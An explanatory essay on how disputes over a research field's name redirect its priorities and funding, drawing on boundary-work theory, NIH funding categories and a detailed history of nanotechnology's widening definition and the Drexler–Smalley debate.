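# How disputes over a research field's name redirect its priorities and funding

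## How can the name of a research field affect who gets funded?

Researchers, funders, universities and journals use the name of a research field, such as immunology or materials science, to group a body of work. Each name has a definition, often unwritten, of which problems count as part of the field. How broad this definition is affects who gets funded, because much research money is reserved for a particular subject. A foundation that pays for cancer research will not consider a proposal on soil, but whether it considers one on the immune system depends on how its staff understand "cancer research". Scientists and officials have had long disputes over the scope of nanotechnology, cybernetics, biosecurity and gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability). They are now disputing the scope of "AI safety", research to prevent harm from artificial intelligence.

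Disputes over a field's name partly involve what sociologists call boundary-work, in which researchers argue that some work belongs to their field and other work does not. Gieryn (1983) introduced the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. He observed that philosophers had failed to agree on what makes science distinctive, yet administrators routinely decided what counted as science. The US National Science Foundation, for example, funded some physicists and no psychics. Gieryn found scientists doing boundary-work to expand into another profession's territory, to keep resources from rivals by casting them as amateurs or pseudo-scientists, and to protect their autonomy. They drew the boundary differently depending on their purpose. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences examined whether open publication was helping the Soviet military. The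 panel separated basic university research from technology when arguing against controls on publication. It stressed how much technology depends on basic research when hinting that universities needed more federal money. Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith, since both descriptions of science are accurate. He expected to find the same style of argument between disciplines and specialties within science.

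People can also cooperate under one name without agreeing on what it means. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) define a boundary object as something loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise. They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, founded in 1908 by its patron, the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander, with the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as director. One of its boundary objects was the state of California. Amateur collectors mapped it by trails and campsites, biologists mapped it by ecological "life zones", and university administrators saw a public they had a duty to serve. Grinnell used the shared aim of preserving California to raise more money for the museum and to develop ecological theories that Alexander had little interest in. According to Schauz and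 Kaldewey, in *Why Do Concepts Matter in Science Policy?*, the vocabulary of science policy can work in the same way. "Basic research", which replaced "pure science" in the United States, linked groups whose interests often conflicted. Schauz and Kaldewey warn against treating such terms as mere funding rhetoric.

### Umbrella terms

An umbrella term is a broad name that gathers different lines of research under one promise to funders. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe how scientists package their work in words that match what is already on the political agenda, while policy makers look for promising fields to justify a research budget. A term takes hold when it suits both sides, as "nanotechnology" did when the US government announced a national programme in 2000. Centres, journals and training courses follow,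 along with arguments over which work is central to the field, peripheral to it or outside it.

Funders who paid for a solution to a problem eventually ask what the research has done about it. The British research councils, for example, pointed to the rising share of older people in the population to justify a £486 million initiative involving all seven councils. The same document tied the new research centres to health and wellbeing in later life, with themes such as physical frailty. People often call the problem "the ageing society", as Rip and Voß note, and that phrase justifies speaking of "ageing research" where scientists might otherwise use the name of a discipline, such as "biogerontology". A cell biologist could find a new source of money in ageing research, but would also have to explain how work on cells relates to frailty in older people.

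Researchers can raise money for a promising field before anyone has agreed on its name. From the 1990s, "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" competed to be the scientific answer to sustainable development, and each found sponsors. Rip and Voß think that once a term is established, researchers can avoid it only at some disadvantage to themselves. Their evidence is a reconstruction of how two fields developed, and they acknowledge that they both worked in those fields and received research money from them. The sequence of events they give is plausible, but they do not measure how much money would have arrived under another name, and they concede that a clinching event can be recognised only in retrospect.

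### Five routes from a word to a budget

A field's name can affect who gets funded through the wording of laws and programmes, calls for proposals, peer review, official statistics, hiring, journals, and outright bans on a defined category.

The legal route begins when a legislature or funder names a purpose and attaches a duty or a sum to it. Officials must then decide which work fits the name, and only that work can draw on the money. AIDS research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, is an example. A federal statute requires the head of the Office of AIDS Research to plan and rank all of the agency's "AIDS activities", according to NIH's research plan for 2015. In the early 1990s NIH and Congress had also agreed on an earmark that reserved 10 percent of NIH's research budget for AIDS, or about $3 billion in 2015, according to Pesquisa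 FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. With so much money reserved for AIDS, someone had to define which research qualified. An advisory group recommended written criteria for what counts as HIV/AIDS research, and a policy for paying part of a grant out of AIDS money, the social science association COSSA reported.

Calls for proposals apply the definition of a field to individual applicants. Applicants write to fit the call, staff set aside proposals that don't fit, and reviewers score the rest. In August 2015, NIH sorted topics into high, medium and low priority for AIDS money, with vaccines and safer treatments among the main priorities. NIH's *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* states explicitly that the ranking determined a project's claim on AIDS funds and did not judge its scientific merit. A sound study could therefore lose its claim on those funds. That December, the agency dropped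 the 10 percent earmark and planned to redirect $65 million of AIDS grants, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. Officials had changed the priorities within AIDS research without renaming it. NIH's *Staff Guidance* (2025) extended this kind of check across the agency by setting procedures for its institutes to review grants against the director's published priorities.

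A field's name also affects funding through official statistics, though more slowly. An agency defines a category, adds up the spending and publishes the total, and advocates then use the total to argue for more. In 2006 Congress ordered NIH to code its grants in a uniform, searchable system, and since 2008 the agency has reported its spending by disease and research area. *How much are we spending?*, a study of Canadian heart research, describes how software matches the text of each application to NIH-wide definitions. A grant counts in full under every category it matches, so the totals add up to far more than NIH has to spend, a problem that *An In-Depth Examination of Surgeon-Scientists' NIH-Funded Areas of Research* points out.

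In *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy* (Torrey, Knable and colleagues, 2020), three psychiatrists with ties to patient groups rated 428 projects from one of these categories, "schizophrenia." The National Institute of Mental Health had funded the projects in 2018, at a cost of $201 million. All three psychiatrists thought 302 of the projects very unlikely to help patients within twenty years. The ratings were subjective, and the three agreed poorly on which projects were likely to help. Still, the advocacy groups planned to have their followers take the result to Congress, and without the category there would have been no list to rate. NIH had no "Disability Research" category until June 2025, according to *Reducing translational science roadblocks to disability research*. Definitions in the database also change. *Exploring static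 and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* reports that the "Alzheimer's Disease" series ends in 2014 and is replaced in 2015 by one that includes related dementias. Anyone who joins the two can mistake the wider definition for a bigger research effort. This is the least direct of the five routes, because a published total affects funding only if someone acts on it.

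Researchers need posts and publications to win grants, so hiring and journal decisions determine who is in a position to apply. A university that creates a chair in a named field will appoint someone whose work fits the name. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* notes that a researcher who fails to win funding may also lose the post. Gieryn describes a thorough exclusion in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where anatomists argued that phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, was not a science. The university denied George Combe, phrenology's leading advocate, the chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and Combe could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiologists nonetheless adopted some phrenological ideas, without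 the people who had promoted them gaining a place in the accepted field.

A funding ban needs an especially exact definition, because officials must be able to decide whether it covers each project. On 9 August 2001 the US government barred federal money for research on human embryonic stem cell lines derived after that day, and the rule stood until March 2009. It did not restrict private or state money. An early version of *Growing Stem Cells*, by Furman, Murray and Stern, points out that the same definition also allowed the first federal funding for work on certain older lines.

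### When a bigger field leaves a programme with less

Whether a broader definition helps a field's original researchers depends partly on their share of the larger budget. In a hypothetical example, one research programme makes up the whole of a narrowly defined field and receives its entire budget of $10 million a year. Funders then widen the definition, and the field's annual budget grows a hundredfold to $1 billion. If the original programme's share falls to 0.5 percent, it receives $5 million a year, half of what it had before.

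| Invented case | Field's budget | Programme's share | Programme's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | $10 million | 100% | $10 million |
| Broad definition | $1 billion | 0.5% | $5 million |
| Broad definition, break-even share | $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
| Broad definition, larger share | $1 billion | 2% | $20 million |

In general, the original programme gains money only if the factor by which the field's budget grows, multiplied by the programme's new share, exceeds its old share. If the budget goes from B₀ to B₁ and the programme's share goes from s₀ to s₁, the programme gains when (B₁ / B₀) × s₁ > s₀. In the example, the budget grows by a factor of 100 and the new share is 0.005. Their product is 0.5, which is less than the old share of 1.

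A falling share therefore doesn't prove harm. In the last row of the table, the programme goes from being the whole field to a fiftieth of it, but its funding doubles. A fall in dollars doesn't prove that the wider definition caused the loss, either. If funders were already losing interest and would have cut the narrow field to $4 million, the programme's $5 million is $1 million more than it would otherwise have had.

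### Evidence that a name caused the shift

Comparing budgets before and after a field changes its name doesn't show what would have happened without the change. To make a stronger case, researchers need to show that the definition changed before the funding did, and to compare the field with a similar one whose definition stayed the same. They should also identify a decision in which an official applied the definition, such as a clause in a budget or a rejected application. Without that document, a scientific breakthrough or a new government might explain the same figures.

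The stem cell rule of 2001 comes close to meeting these conditions. It has a clear date and a written text, and nobody had foreseen its particular form. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, compared 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference, a branch of genetics that arose at about the same time. Researchers in the United States contributed to 34 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers from 1999 to 2010, compared with 29 percent for other stem cells over the same years and 34 percent for RNA interference. The United States lagged at first, but the restriction had no significant effect on the total. State governments had provided funding, including $250 million in 2007 alone, and American scientists had found partners in countries with looser rules.

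Furman and colleagues, cited by the think tank ITIF (2012), found more damage, estimating that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after the 2001 decision. This conflicts less with the result from Vakili and colleagues than it seems to, because they credited a paper to the United States if even one of its authors worked there, and Furman and colleagues attribute the work after 2003 largely to elite American institutions and scientists with foreign partners. The count could hold up while scientists at less well-connected universities dropped out. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that American performance in deriving new cell lines, the activity the rule targeted, fell by about 6 percent relative to the country's embryonic stem cell research as a whole. These studies measure research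 output, and funding may have changed differently. The case also involves a definition that had a funding rule attached from the start, which a name alone does not have.

The rival explanation is that names follow money. A government decides to spend for its own reasons, and researchers then adopt whatever name the budget uses. Rip and Voß themselves describe a grey zone in sustainability research between new work and relabelling, which means describing existing work with a new term without changing the work. Funding also tends to go to fields that already have it. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* found that in Germany's Excellence Initiative, a competition for extra research funds, subjects with more professors and more outside grants were more likely to win, and winners of the first phase were extremely likely to win again. Size and earlier grants would have predicted much of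 the result, even though a list of the winning subjects might suggest that the judges favoured certain names.

The record should look different under each explanation. If researchers adopt a name to get money that is already available, the new titles should appear after the budget announcement, on projects much like the old ones. If a change in definition moved the money, some group should have lost its eligibility when the definition changed and then lost its funding, while comparable groups unaffected by the change kept theirs. Both can happen in the same field, one after the other. A new budget draws researchers to a name, and their numbers then strengthen the case for funding work under that name in the next budget.

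## How did nanotechnology's definition widen, and what happened to the research it first named?

In 1974 Norio Taniguchi, an engineer at Tokyo University of Science, used "nano-technology" to mean machining materials to a precision of about one nanometre (a billionth of a metre). K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the word in the 1980s, but used it to mean building objects molecule by molecule with programmable machines. The US government adopted the word in 2000 for research on structures between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. The budgets it classifies as nanotechnology have since totalled nearly $47 billion, including its request for 2026. Very little of this money has gone to Drexler's proposal. Drexler blames the scientists who adopted the term, while his critics say the proposal could not work.

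### From a way of building to a range of sizes

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in the right position for a chosen chemical reaction. Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003) describes how millions of assemblers, working in parallel, might build a car or a spaceship in hours or days by making blocks of a few thousand atoms and joining them into bigger and bigger units. Drexler expected clean manufacturing, very long lives and the settlement of the solar system, but he also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. In *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, he described desktop-sized factories that would do the same work. For Drexler, research was nanotechnology if it led towards this way of building things.

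Meanwhile, other laboratories were learning to see, move and make very small things by different methods. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, using the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to move them one at a time. Chemists made new forms of carbon, such as hollow cages called fullerenes and tubes called carbon nanotubes. Federal agencies funded some of this work under various headings, and from 1996 their programme officers met to exchange information.

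*The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005) describes how these meetings led to a budget. Neal Lane was President Clinton's science adviser and Thomas Kalil his deputy assistant for technology and economic policy. They set up a working group of agencies in 1998. At a workshop in January 1999, a Berkeley chemist and a Hewlett Packard researcher led the drafting of a research agenda. Lane and Kalil then told the agencies that the White House would fight for nanoscale requests above the amount the budget office had advised. They also collected goals the public would understand, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) at Caltech in January 2000 and proposed to raise nanoscale research funding from $270 million to $495 million. Congress provided $422 million.

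Some of Lane and Kalil's reasons for the funding had little to do with assemblers. They wanted to revive physics, chemistry and engineering, whose federal funding had fallen behind that of biomedical research, and the NNI became the centrepiece of a request for nearly $3 billion more for science. They also thought that world leadership in the field was still undecided. Chemists and materials scientists were drafting the programme before it had a budget, so it is hard to describe them as later arrivals who took it over.

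The NNI's definition is mainly about size. The current wording, in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between approximately 1 and 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". The quoted condition matters because most of chemistry deals with objects in that size range. Lane and Kalil insist that they never meant the NNI to fund all research at the nanometre scale, only work on properties that materials have because they are so small. That test is loose, since a small particle nearly always differs in some way from a larger piece of the same material.

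The range of work that passed the test is wide. In 2023 the government's small-business programmes paid for the following, among hundreds of other topics on the council's list:

- in chemistry, porous crystals for storing hydrogen, and filters that extract gold from wastewater
- in materials, carbon nanotube coatings for telescopes, and greenhouse glass that improves crop yields
- in electronics, indium inks for connecting chips, and probes that find faults in semiconductors
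- in medicine and farming, fat-based particles that slowly release an antidote to opioid overdose, and peptides for controlling invasive ants

A project can meet the size rule without containing any machine that positions molecules, but the rule doesn't exclude such machines. Neither does the legal definition that Congress adopted in 2003, which has no size limit and includes the ability to "manipulate, and manufacture at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels". Drexler's research was formally eligible under both. By 2003 he had started to call it "molecular manufacturing" because so many other people were using his original term, "nanotechnology".

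### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes. Smalley had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and co-founded a company to make carbon nanotubes. He was an early admirer of Drexler and credited *Engines of Creation*, which he read in 1991, with starting his interest in the field. But in September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible.

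Smalley had two objections, both about the "fingers" an assembler would need to control a reaction. Even a simple reaction involves several atoms, and he thought a machine would have to hold each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so too few would fit around the reaction site. He called this the fat fingers problem. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

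Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and three more between the two men for *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without gripping individual atoms. He argued that an assembler would likewise bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position. Their atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction, so nothing else would need to hold them.

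Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, nor can they make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley argued, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

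In his second letter Drexler moved from chemistry to engineering. Conveyors in his factories would carry molecular parts to positioning devices, which would press them together at a chosen spot. The factories would contain no enzymes or roaming robots. In ordinary chemistry molecules meet at random and often react in the wrong place, whereas a machine could keep them apart until they were correctly aligned. He calculated that, for suitable molecules, such steps could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose different conditions or a different product.

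Smalley thought this last concession lost Drexler the argument. He agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had never convinced him that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. To guide the rest, Smalley argued, the arm would need a large, carefully shaped group of atoms at its tip, in other words an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in.

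Smalley was wrong about the need for water. *Is the Revolution Real?*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, points out that chemists had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water, and that some act on vapours with no liquid present. Smalley's doubt about the length of the list of possible reactions was harder to answer. Foresight cites calculations by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and ally of Drexler's, for a tool that places a carbon atom on a diamond surface, twists by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls away to break another. The calculations support that one reaction but leave open how many others would work, and in 2003 nobody had built the tool.

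The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in a comment on a later article in The New Atlantis. Drexler had taken much of his inspiration from the machinery of cells, but he designed gears and conveyors. Jones thinks biological machines work on quite different principles, because physics in water at the nanoscale is so unlike physics in a workshop. If he is right, their existence shows that molecular machines are possible, but not that Drexler's would work.

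The two men were also arguing about who could speak for the field. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats their exchange as part of a political negotiation over whose research counts as nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation. The exchange was boundary-work, as described in the previous section, and Smalley's last letter shows this clearly. After reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He asked other chemists to help him correct that belief.

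### Bill Joy and the fear of losing support

Smalley's concern about frightening the public had grown since April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because small groups could obtain them cheaply, without a state's resources. He feared that self-replicating assemblers might destroy the biosphere. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought similar fears to a larger audience. By 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian environmental organisation, was demanding a moratorium on nanotechnology research.

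Joy's article did no visible damage to the first NNI budget. Lane and Kalil remember "very little opposition", and Congress approved the money later that year. But people who depended on the programme worried about the next budget. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler quotes him as calling the prospect a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare the country away from the NNI. Salon reported that companies also feared that either the grand promises or the warnings would drive off investors just as money was beginning to arrive.

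Drexler thought the denials would backfire. He saw the danger of abuse as a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research sooner, and he expected officials who told the public that assemblers were impossible to face a worse reaction if they turned out to be wrong. But calling assemblers impossible helped Smalley and the companies by separating their nanotubes and coatings from fears about assemblers and from environmentalists' objections to them.

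### The study that disappeared from the 2003 Act

The dispute reached Congress in 2003. According to the House Science Committee, Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, suggested at a hearing in April that the technical community study what nanotechnology could eventually do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), which the committee sent to the House in May, contained a section headed "Study on molecular manufacturing". The section would have had the National Academy of Sciences identify the main barriers, review relevant research and seek a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If it was, the reviewers were to estimate when it might work on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill that month, authorising $2.4 billion over three years, according to the American Institute of Physics'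 *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

The law that President Bush signed on 3 December, two days after the magazine published the Drexler–Smalley letters, called for a different study. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) ordered a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. Chemists already routinely used self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a pattern without anything placing them, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice crystals. At first some commentators assumed that legislators had confused "self-assembly" with "assemblers".

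The evidence suggests that the House's feasibility study was deliberately removed from the bill. Rawstern (2003), in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, collected statements from both camps. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told the journalist Howard Lovy that the group's leaders had complained about the study to Senator John McCain's staff. They wanted the government to focus on technologies with a fairly clear market within about 15 years. In its newsletter, the group celebrated a law without "an elaborate feasibility study of Drexler style molecular manufacturing". Its executive director, Mark Modzelewski, said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He later ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, although Tinker had already described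 the lobbying.

In the final law, Congress dropped the question of whether anyone could build molecular factories but kept a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. For that study, experts were to consider how to guard against self-replicating machines and their release into the environment.

The New Atlantis argued in 2004 that this betrayed the legislators' reasons for spending the money. In the House debate that November, Representative Michael Burgess had spoken of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", which the magazine took to mean that politicians thought they were funding Drexler's revolution. A few speeches are weak evidence of a whole Congress's motives, and Lane and Kalil had given it several other reasons, but the promise of a revolution plainly helped win support for the programme.

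The change of wording is the clearest case in this history of one term replacing another at the request of people with a stake in the outcome. Its financial effect is much less clear, because the House bill reserved no research money for molecular manufacturing. Drexler's supporters lost a possible research agenda under the National Academy's name, which agencies might have used to justify a call for proposals.

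### What the 2006 review recommended

They got part of the study anyway. According to *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, found the question about self-assembly too easy because manufacturers were already using self-assembly to make membranes and medical sensors. So the committee also chose to examine systems that could build complex products with molecular precision, which brought it back to Drexler's ideas.

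The committee explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If, for example, each part had a one-in-a-million chance of being placed wrongly, an object with a million parts would come out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells deal with this by sorting, purifying and checking parts at each stage, and a molecular factory would need some equivalent.

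The committee did find experiments that were steps toward what Drexler had proposed. Researchers had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction. A group at the University of Illinois had covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen atoms with the microscope's tip, leaving a pattern of sites where further reactions could take place. In 2004 scientists in Australia used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. These experiments were all extremely slow, and the committee saw a "vast gulf" between them and a working factory.

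The committee did not agree with Smalley that the machines were impossible. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but concerned devices that nobody could yet make. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the arguments did not amount to a research plan. The range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems could not be "reliably predicted". According to the committee, most nanoscale scientists thought it was too early even to try.

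The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. It suggested identifying directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, choosing basic experiments on which the long-term goal depended, and running proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in themselves. Drexler later summarised this as a finding that research in this direction "deserves support". His summary is fair, but the committee named no sum or agency, and it made support conditional on the kind of experiment missing from Drexler's own work.

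### The budget grew under the wider definition

The NNI has no research fund of its own. Agencies decide what to spend, label part of it as nanotechnology and report the amount, and the NNI publishes the sum. The definition therefore affects both what agencies fund and what they count. NASA's latest figures, for example, include nanotechnology work in its science directorate that it did not report in earlier years. In 2006 the National Research Council complained that the agencies did not report their figures consistently.

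| Fiscal year | Nanotechnology total | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $270 million | Spending before the NNI |
| 2001 | $422 million | Provided by Congress |
| 2005 | About $1.1 billion | Reported by 11 agencies |
| 2013 | $1.8 billion | President's budget |
| 2024 | $2.248 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $2.122 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $1.449 billion | Request |

The 2000 and 2001 figures come from Lane and Kalil, the 2005 figure from the National Research Council, the 2013 figure from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget*, and the last three from the National Science and Technology Council. Requests and actual spending are not strictly comparable, but the growth is far too large for the difference to matter. Part of the growth comes from relabeling existing work, which the next section examines.

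The 2003 Act explains little of this growth. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008, but an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. Lane and Kalil thought the law's main practical effect by 2005 had been more reviews and reporting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the authorised sums ended in 2008. Yet the NNI's total in 2024 was about twice that of 2005. Once agencies had programmes, laboratories and a reporting category under the name, they could keep funding the work without a new law.

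The 2026 request is nearly a third below the 2025 estimate. It would cut nanotechnology spending by about two-thirds at the National Science Foundation and by 40 percent at the National Institutes of Health, while raising the military's by 9 percent. The cuts more likely reflect the administration's view of the agencies than a loss of faith in nanotechnology, which would be expected to produce a more even fall. In 2025 a National Academies panel advised Congress to rename the programme the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus it on shared laboratories and instruments. The NNI is considering the advice.

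### Did any public money reach Drexler's programme?

Foresight wrote that billions had been spent on nanotechnology but that the amount going directly to molecular manufacturing was "nil". It added that none of the two dozen talks at the NNI's 2003 conference discussed the subject. Around 2009, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments that the 2006 review had called for.

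The claim is true of a programme to design and build a molecular factory, which the government never funded. But public agencies did support some research that might lead to one. In the late 1990s, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center ran computer simulations of carbon nanotube gears that closely resembled Drexler's designs. In 2008, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and a Texas state fund backed a project worth just under $10 million. It was led by Zyvex Labs, whose founder, James Von Ehr, had set out to build assemblers. Zyvex worked on the Illinois method of removing single hydrogen atoms from silicon, one of the experiments the 2006 committee had singled out. The US Department of Energy later held a workshop on "atomically precise manufacturing" and funded projects under that name.

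How much of this counts as Drexler's programme depends on the definition. The Zyvex technique controls where a reaction happens to within an atom, which is part of what an assembler would do, but it does not pick up molecular parts and join them into a machine. Jones, replying to Keiper, wrote that researchers had worked a lot on controlling reactions with microscope tips, some of it no doubt with NNI money, and that the approach had so far proved harder and less useful than people expected. The Foresight Institute itself became more careful. Its *An overview of nanotechnology* states only that the "large majority" of NNI support had other aims.

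British funders came closer to testing Drexler's chemistry. In 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the United Kingdom's main public funder of physics and engineering, held a workshop on "software control of matter", directed by Jones, and funded several of the resulting projects. The next year it awarded more than £1.5 million to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly doubted Drexler's designs. Moriarty proposed to use a scanning probe microscope to test whether tools like Merkle's could build diamond structures. In 2011 his group reported flipping pairs of atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone, which was a real advance in positional chemistry but still very far from a molecular factory.

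Together, these grants amount to a tiny fraction of the NNI's budget. Drexler's research could still have gained from such a small share, because it had started with almost nothing. Its supporters did not get the large share they had expected, but there is no sign that they lost existing funding.

### A captured word or an unconvincing proposal

Drexler (2004) blames the wider definition on a coalition of specialists in unrelated fields. In "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding", he argues that Feynman's vision made nanotechnology a buzzword, and that these specialists stretched the word to cover anything with nanoscale features so that their own work could share in the excitement. He says the coalition's leaders later feared that public concern would threaten their funding, so they tried to narrow the word again by excluding the vision that had made it attractive.

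This would explain why, between 2001 and 2003, a leading advocate of the NNI publicly attacked assemblers and a trade group lobbied against a study that would have cost very little. It would also explain a less visible effect that Drexler described to Salon. He believed that scientists who supported molecular manufacturing kept quiet about it to avoid looking like dreamers while the money went to practical work.

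His account of the start of the NNI is weaker. Jones calls the familiar story, in which chemists hijacked a programme that Congress had created for Drexler's vision, "hugely misleading at almost every point". Jones argues that Feynman's lecture was a loose set of ideas and that Drexler's vision was more original than the story allows. An article in Caltech's magazine also questions how influential the lecture was. Most importantly, according to Lane and Kalil's history, agency officials and laboratory scientists planned the programme from the outset. They borrowed some of Feynman's prestige, but they didn't take any budget from Drexler, because he had none.

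The other explanation is that reviewers and programme managers did not believe in the proposal. Such doubts predate the NNI by ten years. In Garfinkel and Drexler (1990), a debate in *Whole Earth Review*, the science journalist Simson Garfinkel challenged the technical basis of assemblers. The 2006 committee, which had made a special effort to consider the idea, found no research plan that an agency could fund. Peer reviewers usually want to know what an applicant will measure in the next three years, and nobody had a good answer for a desktop factory. The later grants also fit this explanation, because they paid for specific experiments by people who knew how to do them.

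Technical doubt does not explain why Congress dropped the study, though. If Modzelewski and Smalley were sure that assemblers were impossible, they could have expected an independent review to prove them right at little cost. The Alliance's stated reason was that the government should back technologies closer to the market. That argument is about priorities and does not depend on whether assemblers could work.

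The lobbying probably explains the change in the 2003 Act, while the lack of experiments probably better explains the shortage of grants. Funding agencies could have supported molecular manufacturing under either official definition, and agencies in both countries sometimes did when someone proposed a concrete test. The two causes also reinforced each other, because Drexler's supporters could do few experiments without early money and so could not persuade reviewers to fund them.

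The agencies' files on rejected proposals would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations. Drexler's would gain strong support if reviewers turned down sound experiments because the applicants mentioned assemblers, or if programme managers ruled such experiments out of scope. The second would gain support if the applications were vague or reviewers objected to particular chemical steps. If there were very few applications, the files would be harder to interpret, since researchers might have been censoring themselves or few of them might have taken the idea seriously. Comparing these decisions with those on quantum computing, which was also far from practical use in 2000 and also needed long-term funding, would help show whether agencies held molecular manufacturing to a higher standard.

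## How much work is merely relabelled when a name attracts or loses money?

Relabelling was common in nanotechnology, but the best figures cover companies rather than university laboratories. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley cite Woolley's 2007 check of 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories. Only 298, or 18 percent, had any nanotechnology capability. The share of relabelled work was probably lower in federal research, because a grant application must pass review, whereas a directory listing costs a firm almost nothing.

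### Companies that called themselves "nano"

Between 2004 and 2006, Granqvist and her colleagues interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms in North America and northern Europe. Most of the firms were start-ups, and all already had some reputation for nanotechnology. The researchers compared what the executives called their firms with what the firms' products and public documents showed. They counted a firm as capable if it worked at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, and 31 of the 51 did.

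Just over a third of the executives claimed the label outright, and a quarter rejected it. The rest used the word with some audiences and avoided it with others. One chief executive sometimes gave her company's full name, which contained "Nano", and sometimes only its initials. She liked the excitement the word caused, but knew that many people took it to mean a firm had no product yet. Another ran a company that had made the same kind of products for 50 years. It had presented itself as a materials company until nanotechnology became a recognised field, then began presenting itself as a nanotechnology company.

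| Executives at | Claimed the label | Hedged | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working at the nanoscale | 46% | Over a third | About a fifth |
| Firms not working at the nanoscale | 25% | 46% | 29% |

Granqvist and colleagues found that executives at capable firms claimed the label nearly twice as often as executives at other firms, but the difference was not statistically significant. If capability made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 28 percent of the time. However, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected among 59 people, and the researchers think capability probably has some influence.

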